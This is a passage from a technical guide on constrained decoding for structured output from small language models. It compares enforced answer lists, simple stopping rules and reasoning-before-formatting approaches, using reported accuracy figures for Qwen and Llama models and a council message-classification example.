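| Qwen3 1.7B | 34% | 34% | 45% |
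| Qwen3 4B | 13% | 67% | 73% |

An enforced list also stops the model from writing anything after its choice. For Qwen3 4B, stopping after the first line accounted for 54 of the 60 points gained, and restricting the answer to the list accounted for the other 6. A developer can therefore test a simple stopping rule before attributing any gain to the list.

Compared with stopping after the first line, the mask turned 698 wrong responses into a correct "None". Most of these, 545, had previously contained no answer that software could read.

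### Reasoning before formatting

If a task needs reasoning, the software can let the model reason freely and enforce the schema only on the final record. The simplest way is to make two calls. The model solves the task in ordinary text in the first call, then converts that text into a record under constrained decoding in the second.

Reddy and colleagues found that drafting an answer before enforcing the schema, rather than enforcing it from the start, raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 80.9% to 83.0%. Drafting does not always recover everything lost to enforcement. On the competition problems, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 43.6% to 52.8%, still far below the 71.4% it scored without a format.

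Lee and colleagues found more favourable results. Writing the answer freely and reformatting it in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Two calls roughly double the number of tokens, which is a considerable load on a phone.

A single call can do the same job if the software turns on the mask partway through. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the schema. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

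The software has to detect reliably when the model switches from reasoning to answering. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a system that starts enforcing its constraint when the model closes its reasoning. If the model skips the reasoning, a program waiting for the closing marker would leave the whole answer unconstrained, so the system also allows a constrained answer from the first token. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the answer is empty, so the developer needs to reserve enough tokens for the record and count empty answers as failures.

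The council's `problem` field probably needs little reasoning, since most messages state the problem directly. Enforcing the four values from the start, while also listing them in the prompt, is a reasonable first choice. Reasoning first is better suited to a field that requires a calculation, such as the number of days since the first report. Alternatively, the model can extract the dates and ordinary code can subtract them.
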